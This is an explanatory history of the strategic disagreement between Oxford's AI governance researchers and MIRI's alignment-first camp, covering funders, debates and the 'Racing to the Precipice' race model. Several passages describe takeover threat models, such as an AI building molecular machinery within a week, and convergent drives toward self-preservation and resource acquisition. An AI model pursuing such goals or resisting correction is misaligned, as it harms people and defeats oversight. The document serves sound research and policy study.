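# AI governance research at Oxford and the priority of technical alignment in the Bay Area, 2000 to 2026

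## The two groups and the question between them

Since the early 2000s, a small number of researchers have worried that artificial intelligence could overtake people at nearly every important task, and that people could then lose control of it. They drew different conclusions about what to work on. At Oxford University, researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and later at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), came to study the institutions, diplomacy and policy that would surround the technology. In Berkeley, near San Francisco, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on the technical problem of making such a system safe, and much of the community around it held that this problem should take priority. MIRI changed course in 2023 and began to argue for an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI.

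### Alignment and governance

AI alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. MIRI's founders first called it "Friendly AI". AI governance covers the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, together with the study of them. Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who set up Oxford's governance programme, made much the same distinction in the programme's research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018). In it, AI safety deals with the technical questions of building AI, and governance deals with the institutions and contexts around the people who build and use it.

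The agenda opens with a hypothetical case that makes the division clearer. A leading laboratory concludes that with a big push it could develop techniques for superhuman ability in strategically important fields in 6 to 24 months. These fields might include cyber-operations, persuasion, intelligence analysis, or AI research itself. The staff know that breakthroughs are likely, but not which capabilities will come first or how several small ones might combine.

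A laboratory that wants to act responsibly needs a method for making its system safe. Without one, it can only refuse to build the system, or build it and hope it is safe. The laboratory also needs enough time to apply the method and some reason to spend that time. Dafoe lists both "time" and "incentives" among the things that governance should secure for the people building advanced AI.

If, for example, the safety method adds six months to the project and a rival is three months behind, the laboratory that uses the method finishes second. If the rival skipped the method, it has protected nobody. Knowing this, the laboratory may skip it too. Researchers call this pattern race dynamics, in which each developer cuts safety for fear that another will finish first. Alignment research could help by finding a method that takes a week instead of six months. An enforceable agreement could help by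 ensuring that neither laboratory falls behind for taking the six months. But the agreement would still depend on someone having invented a method, and the method would protect people only if developers took the time to use it.

### The organisations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, with money from the technology writer James Martin. Sandberg (2024), a former member of staff, tells its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* and warns that his account is biased and incomplete. In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides its director, and much of their work concerned the ethics of human enhancement. AI became central to FHI's work after Bostrom began a book on threats to humanity's survival in 2009. The chapter on AI kept growing and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about AI vastly better than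 humans at all important tasks. Dafoe joined in 2017 to start the Governance of AI Program, which grew into the institute's largest team. FHI had around 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic. It closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its hiring and then declined to renew the remaining contracts.

GovAI's starting date depends on whether one counts its predecessors. On its website, GovAI gives 2018, when Dafoe founded the centre within FHI, and names two earlier groups that it succeeded: the Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale, which began in 2016, and the Oxford programme of 2017. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, counts from the Yale group, writing in GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) that the centre has pursued its mission since 2016. GovAI left the University of Oxford in 2021 and became an independent non-profit.

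MIRI is older than either. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI (2024), the founders at first wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, and turned to the alignment problem around 2003. The institute took its present name after Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought the institute's annual conference in December 2012. MIRI (2013) explained that the two had agreed on the change to avoid confusion. Nate Soares, who later ran the institute, is the other MIRI researcher most important to this history.

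The rationalist community grew up around MIRI, Yudkowsky's writings and the forum LessWrong. It was centred on the Bay Area and interested in reasoning well about hard questions. Building such communities was MIRI's main work from about 2006 to 2012. Oxford also played a part, since LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Sandberg counts among FHI's outreach projects and dates to November 2006.

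Effective altruism, a movement and research field that looks for the most effective ways to do good, connected the two places. Sandberg credits Toby Ord and William MacAskill with drawing its ideas together in Oxford, and Ord worked at FHI. The movement took up FHI's concern with existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. FHI in turn began choosing research topics based on where its work would make the greatest difference. The movement supplied people and money to both sides of the argument described below.

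### What the disagreement is about

Given the same fear, does the next researcher or the next dollar do more for alignment or for institutions?

This question is narrower than which of the two matters more. A donor who believes alignment is the main problem could still fund governance research because hardly anyone is doing it. Another might believe that only a treaty would be enough, but fund alignment because they have given up on treaties. The answer can also depend on the person. Dafoe deliberately did not say what the field should work on first, and advised researchers to specialise by comparative advantage, interest and insight, so a mathematician and a former diplomat could both accept his whole agenda and work on different problems.

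The claim that governance comes second could mean any of three things, and arguments against one often don't refute the others.

They could mean that governance is unimportant because the outcome depends only on technical facts, whatever governments and companies do. It is hard to find anyone in either group who defended this view. In the laboratory case, it would be true only if pressure from a rival had no effect on whether the staff used their safety method.

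They could mean that governance is important but hopeless. On this view, a binding agreement among states would help enormously, but states will not make one or keep it, so work toward it is mostly wasted. MIRI came closest to this position. Looking back, it said that an international halt would obviously be difficult to enact and enforce, and that until recently it had "much more hope" in a solution that relied on aligned AI, though it thought the odds of either were poor. These remarks are about a worldwide halt, which is about the most demanding form of governance, so they are little evidence of what MIRI thought of measures such as safety standards inside a company.

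Or they could mean that governance matters only once alignment is solved, because until someone has a method for building safe AI, there is nothing for a law to require or an inspector to check. But if that method is twenty years away and the race leaves only five years to find it, institutions that slow the race matter before alignment is solved.

As Sandberg tells it, FHI took up governance because it came to think that solving AI safety technically "might not be enough", since getting people to develop and deploy AI safely was a separate set of problems. That is a good reason to do governance work as well as alignment work, but someone who thought that alignment had to come first could agree with it and still put governance off until later.

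When governments take the danger seriously, that is evidence against the view that governance is hopeless, but it does not show whether technical work should come first. MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 after becoming less hopeful about a technical solution and more hopeful about politics. It would have had no reason to respond that way if it had thought governance unimportant.

### Technical work in Oxford, policy work in the Bay Area

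The place names describe the two groups only approximately. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012, but had no governance programme until 2017. Armstrong studied how to keep a powerful AI isolated and use it only to answer questions, and how to make a system indifferent to certain facts about the world, so that it has no incentive to interfere with them. "Corrigibility" (2015), which he wrote with Soares, Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, is about how to build a system that lets its makers correct it or switch it off.

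Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, joined FHI in 2011. Many safety researchers pictured advanced AI as a single agent pursuing its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that a collection of specialised AI services could deliver most of the same benefits without some of the risks. If he was right, alignment researchers have a different technical problem to solve, so Oxford was contributing to the argument about alignment as well as the one about institutions.

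At FHI, Owain Evans researched how machine-learning systems can learn human preferences and how to make reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) safe (Evans, 2020, *Curriculum Vitae*). In one project, he and his colleagues used a human overseer to block a learning system's dangerous actions. From 2019 he also worked for Ought, a research organisation in San Francisco, and he now directs Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley.

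The Bay Area also had people working on strategy and policy. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded AI Impacts in 2014 to answer decision-relevant questions about the future of AI, such as when it might match human ability. The project worked mainly in Berkeley, and MIRI housed it. Dafoe and Evans co-authored Grace's much-cited 2017 survey of AI experts, so the survey is hard to assign to Oxford or the Bay Area alone.

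OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory, had a policy team. Its policy director at the time, Jack Clark, and two colleagues discussed whether policy could keep up with the technology in *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, an interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism. One of the colleagues, Miles Brundage, had come from Oxford, where he was a research fellow at FHI from 2016 to 2018. He then worked at OpenAI until 2024, for a time as its head of policy research.

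Luke Muehlhauser moved from alignment to governance while staying at Bay Area institutions. He was MIRI's executive director until 2015, when he joined Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker in San Francisco with close ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and he now leads its grantmaking on AI governance and international policy, according to its page *Luke Muehlhauser*.

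Dafoe's 2018 agenda is further evidence that the two groups were reading and talking to each other. In the acknowledgements, he thanks Yudkowsky and Soares, among many others, for comments, conversations and related work. He also cites a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky beside Bostrom's book on the danger of misaligned AI. This does not mean that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed Oxford's priorities.

Still, the labels reflect a difference in emphasis. Governance became FHI's largest team, while MIRI says it spent most of its time until 2023 on alignment research and on outreach to people who might do technical work.

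### Shared funders

Open Philanthropy funded all three organisations. It became FHI's most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Sandberg notes that much of the second grant went unspent because the faculty limited hiring.

Open Philanthropy first gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about MIRI's research agenda. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) then announced $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The funder gave more mainly because a machine-learning researcher whom its advisers rated highly had praised one of MIRI's mathematical results. It remained sceptical overall, but thought there was a "nontrivial chance" that this unusual research would prove extremely valuable. The grant therefore does not show that Open Philanthropy agreed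 that alignment comes first.

In 2020 Open Philanthropy's Committee for Effective Altruism Support handled grants to both sides. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7,703,750 for general support. It gave GovAI, in Oxford, $450,000 through a charity called the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, to support visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc.

Two other funders gave to both. The figures below run to July 2022 and come from the reference entries *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* and *Centre for the Governance of AI* on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site.

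| Funder | To MIRI | To GovAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy | over $14.7 million | nearly $3 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | nearly $900,000 | over $600,000 |
| Effective Altruism Funds | over $670,000 | over $170,000 |

By these figures, Open Philanthropy had given MIRI about five times as much as it had given GovAI. The gap overstates its preference for alignment, because GovAI was part of FHI until 2021 and FHI had large grants of its own. MIRI had also been running for much longer.

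Funding for governance grew quickly after the July 2022 count. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists ten grants from 2020 to February 2025 totaling about $13 million, roughly $10 million of it after that count. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records a further $2.8 million.

The two groups shared many funders and colleagues, so their agreement about the danger is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it independently. Their disagreement about what to do is harder to attribute to funding, since much of their money came from the same sources.

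## 2000–2013: why MIRI's founders put a technical solution first

MIRI's founders turned from speeding up AI to the alignment problem around 2003. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early design document, described the features and architecture that a benevolent AI would need. He soon came to think poorly of the design. In an October 2013 conversation that MIRI (2014) transcribed, he recalled inventing about ten theories and finding the flaw in each before he arrived at that design, which he also called "crap". He had assumed from the start that the problem was very hard, so he expected his first ideas to be wrong.

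Yudkowsky (2008) gave his main argument for tackling this problem ahead of politics in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Bostrom, the director of FHI, edited the book with Milan Ćirković for Oxford University Press.

### Unanimous, majoritarian and local strategies

Yudkowsky sorted strategies for reducing a global risk by how many people have to cooperate for them to work.

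A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group refuses to cooperate. If a single hidden laboratory could build an AI that kills everyone, a worldwide ban on building such AIs is a unanimous strategy.

A majoritarian strategy needs the cooperation of most of a large group, such as a country's voters or the members of the United Nations, but it can work even if some refuse. Yudkowsky's example is legislation that requires AI researchers to report publicly how they plan to make their systems friendly, or that penalises researchers whose AIs cause damage. Some researchers would break such a law, but it could still be enough if most AIs turned out friendly and the rest could do only limited harm.

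A local strategy needs only enough skill, determination and money in one place to complete a particular task, which for MIRI was building a Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky regarded unanimous strategies as impossible and local ones as usually the most plausible. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but "vastly easier" than changing politics worldwide, which he did not consider impossible. The comparison is uneven because the money would only pay for an attempt at Friendly AI, which might fail, while a global political change would already be the result that a movement wanted. A fair comparison would include the funded team's chance of success, for which Yudkowsky gave no figure.

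He conceded that a majoritarian strategy can work for people who have decades to build a movement, win recognition for it and defeat its opponents, and that some have succeeded. But history books mostly cover the movements that had an effect, which makes success look more common than it is. Success also depends partly on luck and the public's willingness to listen. He advised anyone unwilling to devote their entire life to such a campaign not to bother, and added that one life would not be enough.

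He applied the same scheme to technology in general. Speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy. Slowing down a dangerous one is a difficult, majoritarian strategy, and halting it tends to require unanimity. The international halt MIRI has sought since 2023 is thus the sort of strategy its co-founder had called impossible.

### Fast takeoff and the first mover

Which strategies can work depends on what AIs are able to do. Yudkowsky thought that human decisions could not change this, so people could not simply pick the strategy they liked best. He considered four possibilities.

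| If this is true of AI | Then this could work |
| --- | --- |
| No single AI can cause a global catastrophe, and a majority of friendly AIs can protect people from an unfriendly minority | A majoritarian strategy: get most developers to build safely |
| People can reliably tell friendly AIs from unfriendly ones, and can give the friendly ones power that they can later take back | An easy local strategy: build some friendly AIs and choose them as allies |
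| The first AI past some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself, decides the outcome | A difficult local strategy: build that AI safely on the first try |
| A single AI can destroy humanity, and no friendly AI can stop people from building more | Only a unanimous strategy, which Yudkowsky thought meant doom |

He planned mainly for a scenario in which the first AI determines the outcome. In that scenario, a law that 99 out of 100 developers obey gives no protection if the hundredth finishes first.

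Even Yudkowsky's majoritarian case assumes that someone has already found a method for building friendly AI, so here he did hold that governance has to wait for alignment. He had a different objection to a worldwide halt, which was that nobody could achieve it.

He expected a first mover because he expected a fast takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI in days to months. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good had described the mechanism, in which machines clever enough to improve themselves would then spot further improvements. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) weighed this against the possibility of diminishing returns, since an AI might make the easiest improvements first.

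They still expected rapid progress, partly because they thought software was holding AI back. Hardware would keep improving while programmers looked for the right design, so whoever found it could run many fast copies at once. The resulting AI might become superintelligent before researchers and policy-makers could develop adequate safety measures. But if progress depends on scarce hardware, a developer can't multiply its systems so quickly, and governments can count and restrict the hardware. Compute governance, policy that works through chips and data centres, relies on this.

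Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter also describes how an AI could turn fast thinking into physical power. After working out how proteins fold, the AI orders custom-made ones from laboratories and uses them to build molecular machinery within about a week. If it thinks a million times faster than a person, that week is equivalent to more than 19,000 years of human thinking. Yudkowsky said this was only a scenario he had thought of, and that the AI might find a better way. But if anything like it is possible, a legislature that needs months to pass a law would be far too slow to respond.

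Yudkowsky thought that such jumps were likely, though he would not give a narrow confidence interval. He also compared the consequences of guessing wrong. He argued that preparing only for slow progress would fail catastrophically if a first mover appeared, while people who prepared for a first mover would lose little if progress were slow, because they could use what they had learned and switch to making most AIs friendly. But by his own account a political movement takes decades, and his comparison leaves out the possibility that people who wait to see whether progress is slow before starting one will start decades late.

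To rank politics second on these grounds, one has to accept four premises:

- Takeoff will be fast. Otherwise governments could learn from early failures.
- A first mover will decide the outcome. Otherwise it could be enough for most developers to obey a law.
- A small team can solve the technical problem. Otherwise the local strategy fails too.
- Governments are unlikely to understand the danger in time. A government that understood it ten years ahead could act before takeoff began, however fast takeoff was.

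The 2010 paper deals more with whether governments could enforce an agreement than with whether they would understand. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had suggested restricting dangerous technologies worldwide. Yudkowsky and colleagues replied that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive treaty difficult to enforce, and gave this as a reason for making Friendly AI the institute's primary approach. They still hoped to start a research programme on institutions, to find better methods of international cooperation and ways to avoid an arms race that the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win.

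### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson, a research associate at FHI, rejected both the fast-takeoff and first-mover arguments. He and Yudkowsky debated them in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, and a later book collects their posts.

Hanson expected progress to be more gradual and widely shared. He argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements, and that organisations constantly copy, buy and build on each other's work. A team with a better technique would gain an edge, but it would still depend on tools and knowledge from the wider economy, and others would catch up. To overtake the world, a single project would have to improve faster than everyone else combined while sharing almost nothing. He thought AI could make the whole economy grow much faster, but doubted that one project could leave the rest behind.

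Yudkowsky's chapter offers human evolution as a counterexample. People differ only slightly from chimpanzees, but their ancestors crossed certain thresholds a little earlier, and humans ended up with all the technology. A small advantage in the design of a mind can therefore matter enormously. But human technology also grew because large numbers of people shared what they learned over thousands of years, which is closer to Hanson's picture. The comparison is stronger evidence that one kind of mind can dominate others than that one project can pull ahead in a week.

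If Hanson was right, institutions would have much more to contribute. Governments would see accidents while AI systems were still weak enough to contain, and could then write rules, inspect developers and make them pay for damage. Yudkowsky's classification would then favour a majoritarian strategy. But a treaty would not necessarily be easier, because if many developers advance together, more of them have to sign and comply, and each has rivals close behind.

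Yudkowsky agreed that the speed of takeoff mattered this much. In the 2013 conversation, he said he would be "much more optimistic" about how civilisation would handle the problem if he expected a series of AI disasters of gradually increasing size. He did not expect the early disasters to resemble those a self-improving AI would cause.

### Muehlhauser's open questions

In 2012, four years after that debate, Muehlhauser still treated the choice of strategy as unsettled. His series of LessWrong posts, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, set out to compare several possible investments, including forming a Friendly AI team, raising awareness, finding ways to confine AI systems, and influencing which technologies arrive first.

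Several of his questions were about policy, such as how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race and how people worried about AI should deal with governments and corporations. He also listed questions from a workshop held after MIRI's 2011 conference, including how abrupt an AI takeoff would be and how difficult it would be to stabilise the world so that researchers could work on Friendly AI slowly. If stabilising the world was feasible, political work might be the best way to help the technical researchers.

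In the comments, someone from FHI said that its researchers, unlike MIRI's, did not accept that a fast takeoff and an AI takeover were inevitable. They separately estimated the chances that AI would arrive this century, that a fast takeoff would follow, and that this would end in disaster. Their estimates for each step ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, and the commenter thought that multiplying them gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of all three.

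The commenter was recalling these figures from memory and could not find the originals, so they are weak evidence of what FHI believed. They do suggest that the Oxford group took slower takeoffs more seriously, and a slower takeoff would give institutions more time to act. But the commenter did not conclude that politics came first. The commenter thought that efforts to stop people from building dangerous AI were unlikely to succeed and that Friendly AI was unlikely to be ready in time, and so wanted to explore other technical routes, such as an AI that only answers questions. When asked to compare strategy research with direct work on the problem, the commenter wanted both, with possibly more strategy for the time being.

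At the beginning of 2013 Muehlhauser moved the other way, from strategy research to technical research, and he explained why in the October conversation. He thought MIRI needed to start making technical progress because nobody else would. He expected that trying to design safe systems would answer some strategic questions that philosophers could not answer by reasoning alone. Technical work also attracted more capable people and interested more academics.

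Another of his reasons was that FHI, at Oxford, and other organisations were now doing the strategy research, community-building and rationality training that MIRI used to do. Someone who valued strategy and technical research equally could have made the same choice for this reason. Muehlhauser also wanted people from MIRI's technical workshops to think about strategy, so he was starting a reading group for them on a draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

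### The October 2013 conversation

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky held the conversation with three critics from the effective altruism community. Holden Karnofsky was co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy. Dario Amodei was a biophysics postdoc at Stanford and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Jacob Steinhardt was a computer science graduate student at Stanford. MIRI (2014) also published a summary of their disagreements, which all the participants approved.

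Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem on its own, and that he did not expect this to change. He therefore thought MIRI should "just go do it", by gathering people who could map the theoretical problems and finding the money to pay them. He did not think MIRI had to build the AI itself, but he had never had much hope of approaching a careless project thirty years later and handing it results that would make its AI safe, because the builders would have to design for safety from the start.

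Karnofsky thought the problem was too big for a team Yudkowsky had trained himself, and that it needed a large academic field, like string theory. He also thought many of the hardest problems could wait until researchers had more advanced AI tools to help. Muehlhauser granted that it was reasonable to ask how a non-profit could build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built an unsafe one.

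Yudkowsky replied that progress might be too fast for anyone to make use of the better tools, and that he did not see how a large public field could keep its knowledge from people who would misuse it. He estimated that only about 10 per cent of the work on a Friendly AI was giving it the right values, and the other 90 per cent was building the AI itself to an unusually strict standard. He expected that if everyone knew how to build a friendly AI, somebody would have known how to build an unfriendly one five years earlier.

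If safety research spreads dangerous knowledge, a small team has a good reason to work in private. This is also a reason for governance, because someone has to control how people use that knowledge. Karnofsky said that people had sometimes agreed to hold back from a dangerous technology until they were ready, often with a government taking control of it. He named no cases, and later suggested looking for some.

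The participants then argued about whether governments could understand the danger. Yudkowsky brought up Leo Szilard, the physicist who pressed others to take nuclear chain reactions seriously and whose efforts led to Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt. Roosevelt acted on the letter, but Yudkowsky thought a president would ignore one like it today. Amodei answered that the geneticist George Church had written to President Obama and received $100 million, though he admitted that it had taken more than one letter. Karnofsky added that it isn't hard to win powerful people's support for caution once a technology appears to have military implications.

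Yudkowsky ranked dangers by how easily people understand them. Asteroids were the easiest, followed by global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and finally AI. He thought governments could understand the first three but not nanotechnology or AI. He also believed that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation Drexler had co-founded, had tried and failed to engage academics, and this had influenced much of his own strategy. Amodei thought Yudkowsky was underestimating governments. He believed that DARPA, the American military's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns.

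Church's success is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who accepted that leading AI researchers might get $100 million out of politicians by talking about terrorism but doubted that they could explain alignment. The DARPA case is better evidence, if Amodei remembered it correctly, because an agency gave up a capability for safety. But one agency can turn down a grant much more easily than rival states can keep an agreement.

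None of the participants discussed at length what would follow if governments built advanced AI, but a LessWrong post, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, did. The post argued that powerful militaries were unlikely to leave AI research in private hands indefinitely, so there was a decent chance that a government would get there first. Hostility between states could then lead the builders to take more risks and make worse judgements. On this view, relations between states matter even if takeoff is fast and the first AI decides everything, because they affect how carefully its builders work. The post also warned that talking too openly about an arms race could speed it up.

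The critics were also more hopeful than Yudkowsky about AI researchers. Amodei suggested that the field would take safety seriously once advanced AI looked close. Steinhardt thought that developers would have strong incentives to work out how to specify an AI's goals before it became superhuman. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on that, Steinhardt did not know of anyone, and Yudkowsky predicted that the answer would be the same in thirty years. He was too pessimistic, since Evans and others were studying how machine-learning systems could learn human preferences before the decade ended. It is still unclear whether such methods would work on a superintelligence.

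Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard. Karnofsky mainly wanted MIRI to persuade machine-learning researchers that the danger was real, so that they would be careful and work on the problem. Neither he nor Amodei was asking MIRI to put governance first.

Both sides saw the value of more time. Muehlhauser said many other approaches would become possible if they could convince the whole world to stop building AI and proceed in the safest, slowest way. One was an AI that answers questions without having goals of its own. Yudkowsky thought this might be possible but would take fifty years longer than a Friendly AI. He said people could do almost anything with 200 years to work on it. He left such designs out of his plans because he expected someone to build a more dangerous AI first.

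## 2008–2016: Oxford studies the race to build advanced AI

Researchers at FHI began to study Yudkowsky's expectation that someone would build a dangerous AI first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) published *Racing to the Precipice* in October 2013, the same month Yudkowsky spoke with Muehlhauser and the three critics. The paper presents a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Armstrong and his coauthors wanted to know how much safety each team would give up to win, and what would lead it to give up less.

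The paper was an FHI technical report, but according to MIRI, Carl Shulman contributed to it while he was a research fellow there.

### The race model

Each team has a capability, c, which measures how good it is at building AI. It also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

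The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions matter, because the race ends when the first AI is built.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster. A team that cuts its precautions is more likely to win, but more likely to cause a disaster if it wins.

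Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by an amount Δ. The leader chooses a safety level s. The second team can respond in two ways:

- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, and the second team values that success at 1 − e, so it expects s(1 − e).
- It can undercut the leader. Because it starts Δ behind, it has to set its own safety just below s − Δ. It then wins, and expects about s − Δ.

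The second team has no reason to undercut as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ. This simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting its rival to overtake it, and safety cannot exceed 1, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e).

Armstrong and colleagues give this formula. They were looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

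For example, if the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. If it chose 0.5 instead, its rival could expect a payoff of 0.3 from undercutting it and only 0.25 from letting it win, so the rival would race. If enmity is 0.25, the leader can choose 0.8, and the risk falls to 20 per cent. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, it can choose complete safety.

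In this example, reducing the teams' enmity cuts the risk by two-thirds, although their ability to build AI and their safety methods stay the same. This gives someone who fears misaligned AI a reason to study diplomacy. Armstrong and colleagues suggested lowering enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They also said that teams which coordinated well enough might agree to take more precautions than they would in equilibrium.

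### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the overall risk by drawing each team's capability at random from the range 0 to µ. When µ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. When µ is close to 0, skimping decides the race, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

They compared three situations. In one, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In another, each team knows only its own capability. In the last, every team knows everyone's. Setting µ to 2 in their formulas gives these risks of disaster:

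| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capabilities | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The risk is always lowest when the teams know nothing about capabilities. A team without this information gains little by cutting safety slightly, since the cut changes who wins only if the team happens to be almost level with a rival. But the cut makes a disaster more likely whenever the team wins. Once capabilities are public, a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

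Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to not knowing their own teams' capability. The researchers knew what money and skills they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

The risk is sometimes lower when teams know about their rivals than when they know only about themselves. With two teams, and enmity and µ both at 0.5, it is 78 per cent when teams know only their own capabilities and 67 per cent when they know everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested encouraging teams to share more information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it private when either is higher.

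Adding teams raises the risk in most cases, so they thought the most helpful way to change the number of competitors was to encourage groups to merge. But adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and µ is high. At µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. In this situation only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

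The results on information pose a problem for agreements between rivals. Inspectors who check that a laboratory is keeping its promises may also learn how advanced it is and pass this on. But secrecy, as the paper acknowledges, makes trust and therefore agreement harder to achieve. The model does not include an agreement for inspectors to check, so it cannot show which effect is larger.

### Limits of the model

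Armstrong and colleagues called the model simple and listed several ways to refine it. Teams could have vague information about one another, hate some rivals more than others, or be unsure how safe their precautions are. They could also adjust their precautions step by step, whereas the model assumes they are already at equilibrium. The paper excludes enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

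The model also has no government, so nobody can pass laws, inspect teams or punish them for cutting corners. The model shows how much the world would gain if enmity fell, but does not estimate how likely diplomats are to reduce it.

In the model, every team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to fall behind. This assumption matters most for the disagreement with MIRI, whose researchers thought that nobody yet had a method for doing so. If the best available precautions reached a safety level of only 0.3, the risk of disaster would be at least 70 per cent even if no team cared who won.

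Alignment researchers could also help by reducing how much safety lowers a team's score. The paper assumes that each unit of safety lowers the score by one unit. If researchers halved this loss, a team's score would be c − s/2. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader could then choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the risk would fall from 60 to 20 per cent. Halving enmity had the same effect. In this extended version of the model, better alignment methods and better relations between rivals can substitute for each other, and the choice between them depends on which is easier to achieve.

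Miles Brundage, who joined FHI in 2016, doubted that the trade-off between safety and capability was as simple as the model assumes. Katja Grace of AI Impacts quoted his comments in *Superintelligence 28* (2015), part of her notes on Bostrom's book. Brundage pointed out that many AI researchers might sincerely care about safety, and that customers might prefer ethical companies. If AI systems came to work closely with people over long periods, safer systems might also be more useful. In these cases, a team could improve its position by taking precautions. He thought the model was probably too simple to describe reality and was mainly useful for testing assumptions and inspiring better models.

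One reader replied that policy should concentrate on cases where incentives are bad, since the market will help with the others. This is a fair point about where to spend effort, but if precautions often help a company win, the race is less dangerous than the model implies and a treaty has less to fix.

Dafoe still cited the model when he made the case for governance research in his 2018 agenda. He used it to support the claim that a race makes misaligned AI more likely, because safety measures plausibly take time and resources.

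### Alignment and collaboration in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom discussed the race again in *Superintelligence*, but much of the book is about what he called the control problem, which is largely the problem of alignment. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review in the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) explained why Bostrom expected a catastrophe by default. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make an AI kind. Agents with very different goals would also find many of the same things useful, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources.

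Giving the AI a pleasant-sounding goal is not enough either. Armstrong suggested that an AI instructed to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Bostrom examined many ways to avoid such outcomes and found most of the intuitively appealing ones dangerous.

Brundage considered this analysis of long-term AI safety a more significant contribution than the later chapters on strategy, which he found clear but "fairly abstract". For example, Bostrom had called for cooperation without saying how to get competing companies to invest in one another. Bostrom treated politics and alignment as part of the same problem, so the book is poor evidence that Oxford ranked politics above alignment in 2014.

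Grace covered the strategic chapters in a *Superintelligence* reading group that she ran on LessWrong for MIRI. According to her notes, Bostrom expected collaboration between AI projects to increase safety and slow progress, which would give people time to think about their responses. He also expected teams to share more ideas about safety, conflict over the race to do less damage, and the benefits to be spread more fairly.

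Bostrom thought the parties might find it easier than expected to agree on how to share the gains. A person who already has a fortune gets little from a second one, so each party can give up a large part of a vast prize without losing much. But he noted that people might keep wanting more wealth if, for instance, they could use it to live longer.

Bostrom also saw a reason to begin early. Before anyone knows who will win, each party has reason to favour sharing because it might lose. But few people take the project seriously at that stage. He suggested that researchers could start by promoting a common good principle, under which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals".

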